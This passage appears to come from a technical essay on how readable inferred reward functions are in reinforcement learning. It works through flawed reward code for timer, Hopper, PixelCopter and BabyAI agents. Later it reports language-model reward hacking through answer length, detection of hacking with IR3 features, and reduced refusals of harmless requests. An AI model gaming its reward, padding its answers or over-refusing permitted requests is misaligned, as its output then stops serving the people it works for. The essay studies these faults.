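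Some algebra shows that it doesn't. Let $a$ be the number that stands for the agent's action. The last step of the formula returns the smaller of $a/10$ and $z$, where $z$ is 1 if two intermediate quantities are equal and 0 otherwise. One of these quantities is minus an absolute value, so it is never above zero. The other is either $a^2$ or a number of at least 0.1, so it is never below zero. They can be equal only when both are zero, which requires $a = 0$, and the smaller of 0 and 1 is then 0 anyway. In every case, the formula reduces to

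$$r = \frac{\min(a, 0)}{10}.$$

The position, distances, cosines and tangent all drop out. If the game numbers its actions from 0, this reward is always zero and an agent cannot have learned anything from it. Sheikh and colleagues do not give the numbering, and the printed formula may differ from the code they ran. The formula is hard to read but short enough to simplify by hand, unlike a network with 5,634 weights.

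### Names, length and goals

| | Android timer | Hopper | PixelCopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | about 220 lines | 36 lines | 22 operations |
| Inputs have names | yes, the labels on the screen | no | yes, in the paper |
| A reader can tell the goal | yes | no | no |
| What a close reading reveals | some misread instructions | a bonus that is really a penalty | only the action matters |

The longest of the three programs is the easiest to read because its named steps let a reader understand the top level first and open a helper function only when something looks odd. Its length still matters to someone who wants to check every line. Names alone don't make a program easy to read, since the PixelCopter program is harder to follow even though its inputs are named.

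More importantly, the timer program describes a task, since it compares a requested time with a displayed one. The Hopper program instead lists differences between two sets of data, which is enough for a high fitness in GRACE.

Part of the timer program's clarity also comes from its inputs. The language model had an instruction in English and a screen description full of words such as "Timer" and "minutes", whereas for Hopper it had only columns of numbers. Writing a reward as code doesn't supply meaningful quantities that the data lacks. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that in robotics, the reliability of even an interpretable reward program depends on whether the code and the available state variables capture the intended objective.

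### Finding mistakes and correcting them

The timer program finds the requested time by looking for a number followed by "hour", "minute" or "second". It checks for the abbreviation "min" only if it finds none of these, and it defaults to 60 seconds if the instruction contains no number.

| Instruction | Time the program looks for |
|---|---|
| "5 minutes" | 5 minutes |
| "30 min" | 30 minutes |
| "1 hour 30 min" | 1 hour |
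| "an hour" | 1 minute |

A reader can see that the last two rows are wrong. The third needs one search pattern changed to accept "min" as well as "minute", and the fourth needs a rule for numbers written as words. Sapora and colleagues had only 12 recordings of people setting a timer, so a test on held-out recordings could easily miss both mistakes.

The Hopper program is harder to repair. A reader can see that the comment and the code disagree about features 0 and 1, but can't tell which to change, because nothing in the program shows what the reward should be. Reversing the sign would make the code match the comment, but it might make the reward better or worse. To find out, someone would have to go back to the trajectories or train another agent.

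### From the reward to the behaviour

A person can read a reward program to see how much reward each state gives. The agent's behavior also depends on how these rewards add up over a run, which can be surprising even when the code is clear.

GRACE's later BabyAI program, for example, gives a reward of 100 when the agent faces the target object and $1/(1+d)$ when it is $d$ cells away. An agent that stands next to the target and looks the other way therefore receives 0.5 on every step. BabyAI ends the run on success, so facing the target stops these rewards. The agents trained with a discount factor of 0.999, so delaying the reward of 100 by one step reduces its value by only 0.1. The highest-reward policy is therefore to wait beside the target and turn towards it just before time runs out, although the obvious prediction from the code is that the agent will go straight to the target and face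 it.

The agents that Sapora and colleagues trained to go to a red ball succeeded every time. This success rate doesn't show whether they never discovered the waiting strategy or waited and then turned in time. The flaw comes from rewarding closeness itself. A potential-based bonus, which rewards changes in closeness, would not change the best policy.

The timer program may have the same flaw, depending on whether the simulator ends the run once the agent enters the right digits. If the run continues, the program gives a reward of 100 on every later step, so waiting loses a lot of reward. If the run ends, an agent that pauses after typing 50 gains 0.67 per step and loses only 0.1.

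### Proving that dropping a key does not pay

A proof covers every possible run, including those no agent has tried. In the DoorKey sketch by Zhou and Li, $?_4$ is the reward for picking up the key and $?_5$ is the reward for dropping it. The constraint $?_4 + ?_5 \le 0$ should prevent an agent from gaining net reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key.

Suppose $?_4$ is not negative. A MiniGrid agent can hold only one object at a time, so its pickups and drops must alternate, starting with a pickup. After $n$ complete rounds it has earned

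$$n\,(?_4 + ?_5) \le 0,$$

and if it then picks up the key once more, it has earned at most $?_4$. However long it plays with the key before unlocking the door, it can therefore never collect more than the reward for a single pickup. After the door is unlocked, the sketch pays nothing for handling the key. Discounting doesn't create a loophole, because after the first pickup each drop comes before the pickup that would make up for it.

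A computer can check a finished program just by inserting the inferred values into the inequality. This check is worth doing because training penalises violations but does not rule them out. A similar calculation works for the timer program. Partial credit is at most 0.99 per step, and runs last 20 steps in training, so an agent that never enters the right time earns at most 19.8 points, far less than the 100 for entering it once.

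The proof about the key relies on several facts that the program doesn't contain. The designer's `event` function has to recognise every drop. If an agent could put the key in a box without triggering a "drop" event, it could take the key out again and collect $?_4$ each time. The sketch also gives a reward of $?_2$ whenever the agent unlocks a door, which is safe only if nobody can lock the door again. The constraint doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach the goal.

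A check is also reliable only if the property it tests is correct. Zhou and Li's door-closing constraint, for example, is printed with its sign reversed. If the reward for unlocking is 0.5, a checker using the printed constraint would accept a penalty of 0.6 for closing the door and reject one of 0.1.

How much a computer can prove about a reward function depends on the notation. For an ordinary finite automaton, standard algorithms can settle questions such as whether two machines agree on every input. Zhou and Li note that their symbolic reward machines, whose conditions can refer to the whole trajectory, keep such guarantees only under tighter restrictions. No algorithm can answer these questions for every Python program. A developer can still prove particular facts by hand, as above, or run the code on thousands of generated inputs, which would quickly turn up the "1 hour 30 min" case.

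### When a hard-coded assumption fails

Sapora and colleagues warn that reward code can be brittle. It can fail completely if a small change in the environment violates an assumption in the code, whereas neural networks often degrade more gradually.

The timer program contains many such assumptions. It looks for a tab with the English label "Timer" and recognises times in only a few formats. On a phone set to French, it might recognise neither the tab nor the time, and an agent that set the timer perfectly could earn no reward. The program would not raise an error. Someone who noticed the problem could still trace it to the line containing the label, whereas a neural reward has no such line to find.

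Sapora and colleagues also see their proposed hybrids of code and neural networks as a remedy for brittleness. They have not tested the idea, but they expect a program containing one small network to stay largely interpretable.

If the code could call an object detector, a reward for their example of navigating to a cat could be very short:

```python
def reward(image):
    cat = detect("cat", image)
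    return 1.0 if cat and cat.distance < 1.0 else 0.0
```

Anyone can read this program, but it describes the reward correctly only as long as `detect` finds cats and nothing else. A detector that mistakes one image in a thousand for a cat looks accurate on ordinary photographs, but an agent in training can earn reward by finding a view that fools the detector and staying there. Any proof about the program would also depend on the detector being correct, which nobody can establish by reading the code.

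### How people would have to test readability

Sapora and colleagues, Sheikh and colleagues, and Zhou and Li support their claims that their programs are interpretable by printing and explaining them. None of their experiments measures whether other people can read the programs, predict their effects or correct them. Sheikh and colleagues knew their system better than any outside reader would, yet their description of the PixelCopter formula doesn't match the printed code. This suggests that people can overestimate how well they understand a short formula.

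Researchers could use the faults described above to test whether code makes a reward's faults easier to find and fix. They could give one group of programmers the timer code and another group a neural reward that they can run on any screen, then ask both groups to identify which instructions the reward gets wrong and repair it. The share of faults each group found and fixed, and the time it took, would directly measure the benefit of code. The study should also include a program like the Hopper reward, because the timer program is reward code at its most readable.

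### Readable rewards for language models

Language models are now among the agents whose rewards people most want to inspect, and their trajectories are written answers. Two 2026 methods infer explicit rewards for language models, but both return a score built from features rather than a program.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, which describes each answer by eight numerical features: its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers, and its output becomes the reward. The classifier has 44 weights, which cover the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations for adult or child users, and a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned from them.

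Reading the weights exposed a fault in one run, in which the researchers first trained the model to imitate the demonstrations and then trained it on a fixed version of the reward. The weights on length were positive for both audiences. For adults, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens (pieces of words) multiplies the classifier's odds that it is a demonstration by about ten, ignoring the products of length with other features. The model's average answer grew by this same amount during training, although the demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. By the end, the classifier scored a demonstration above one of the model's answers only about 8% of the time.

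Wiliński and colleagues kept the average length near 648 tokens by refitting the classifier to the model's recent answers throughout training, rather than correcting the weights by hand. When another language model compared the trained models with the original, the one trained on the refitted reward won 85.8% of the decided cases, and the one trained on the fixed reward won 58.1%. Leaving length out of the features worked nearly as well, with 83.7% for a fixed reward. This is a documented case of people reading an inferred reward, finding the feature that a model was exploiting and confirming that a remedy worked.

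In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) fit a neural reward and then make it readable. They compare a model's answers before and after training on human preferences, and fit a network that scores the later answers higher. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, splits that score into a sum of many features, only a few of which are active for any one answer. GPT-4o labels each feature, with terms such as "restatement" or "padding", based on the passages that activate it most strongly.

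Beigi and colleagues tested the method on five reward models that they knew, and the recovered scores ranked answers much as the real ones did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. To detect reward hacking, in which poor answers get high scores, they look for features that are unusually active on known examples of it. In three test settings, a detection score based on these features was higher for a hacked answer than for a normal one 86% to 91% of the time. Penalising the features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. Finding these features requires roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, so the approach is less useful against kinds that nobody has noticed yet.

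The PARED and IR3 rewards are both sums, so a person can see how much each part contributes and remove or penalise it. However, a sum can express the order of events only if one of its features already contains that order. The names of the parts need the same caution as the cat detector, because PARED's helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from another language model, Gemma 3, and IR3's labels are GPT-4o's summaries of what a feature responds to. A program could add conditions, such as rewarding length only when the user asks for detail, but it would still have to call a model to rate helpfulness.
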